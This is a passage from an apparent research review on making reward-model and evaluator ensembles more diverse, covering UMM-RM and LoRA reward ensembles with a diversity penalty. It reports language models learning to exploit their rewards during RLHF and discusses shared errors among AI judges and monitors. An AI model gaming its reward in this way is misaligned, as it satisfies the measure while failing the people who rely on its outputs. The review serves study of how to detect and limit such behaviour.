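In their test on school mathematics, five evaluators chose among 32 candidate solutions. Choosing by the plain average of their scores gave a correct solution for 10% of the problems, though about 37% of the problems had a correct candidate. Together, the five evaluators did 2.8 points better than the average single evaluator. None of the more complex ways of combining the scores clearly beat the plain average, which agrees with Kohli's result for votes.

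Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, create differences through structure instead of a penalty. They make eight copies of some layers of a reward model. One copy processes every input, and a learned rule determines which of the other seven process each word. After training, they merge the copies into one. On a language model with 1.1 billion weights, the merged model generally gave better results, as scored by a larger reward model, than averaging four reward models trained from different seeds.

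With a weight of 0.1 on the common copy, the language model learned to exploit the reward. Among the four settings, final quality was lowest at 0.9 and highest at 0.5. This suggests that too much and too little sharing can both be harmful, but the result comes from one small model, and some reward hacking remained in the main experiments.

### A diversity penalty on reward models

In *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used an explicit diversity term to train a reward model ensemble of five LoRA adapters on one language model. They found that random starting weights left the adapters too similar for their disagreement to be a useful warning.

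Their remedy stacks one weight matrix from each adapter into a single tall matrix A and rewards a high value of

‖A‖* / ‖A‖F.

The ratio is the sum of A's singular values divided by the square root of the sum of their squares. It is higher when the rows point in more varied directions. If two adapters each have one row of length 1, the ratio is 1 when the rows are identical and 1.41 when they are perpendicular.

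The table gives the share of human or simulated preferences that each ensemble predicted correctly.

| Base model | One fully trained reward model | Five ordinary adapters | Five adapters with the diversity term |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-330M | 69.4% | 69.7% | 69.7% |
| Llama2-7B | 68.5% | 71.0% | 72.0% |

The diversity term adds one point with the larger model and nothing with the smaller one. An ensemble of ordinary adapters gives most of the improvement over a single reward model. These figures are for whole ensembles, so they do not show how much accuracy each adapter lost because of the term.

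Two problems from earlier experiments could also arise here. First, the term acts on weights, and perpendicular weights can still respond to much the same feature, as the blocked directions in Yunis's image networks showed. Second, the main loss depends only on the adapters' average reward, so this is joint training, which leaves room for learner collusion.

The clearer benefit of the diversity term was that the adapters' disagreement kept rising during training as the language model's answers moved further from familiar ones. With ordinary adapters, disagreement rose quickly at first and then was little further use as a warning. Training on the average reward alone still led to reward hacking. Zhai and colleagues prevented it in their summarisation test by subtracting a multiple of the adapters' disagreement from the reward. Their main comparison was with a single reward model without this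 subtraction, so it does not separate the effects of the diversity term and the subtraction.

This method works when the adapters give a bad answer different scores. It would not have stopped the habits that every reward model in Eisenstein and colleagues' study scored highly, unless the diversity term had led some adapters to score them low.

None of the studies described here trained language-model judges or monitors with a diversity penalty. Apart from Zhai and colleagues' reward adapters, the closest work is ND-LoRA, whose largest gains in detecting hallucinations only brought a small model to about chance. A direct test could train two judges on the same labelled claims, with and without a penalty on conditional redundancy, then count how many false claims both accept and how many true claims either rejects in a new set. If each judge started with a 10% error rate and their errors had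 a correlation of 0.36, a penalty that lowered the correlation by 0.1 would reduce the number of false claims both accept only if it raised each judge's error rate by less than about two percentage points.
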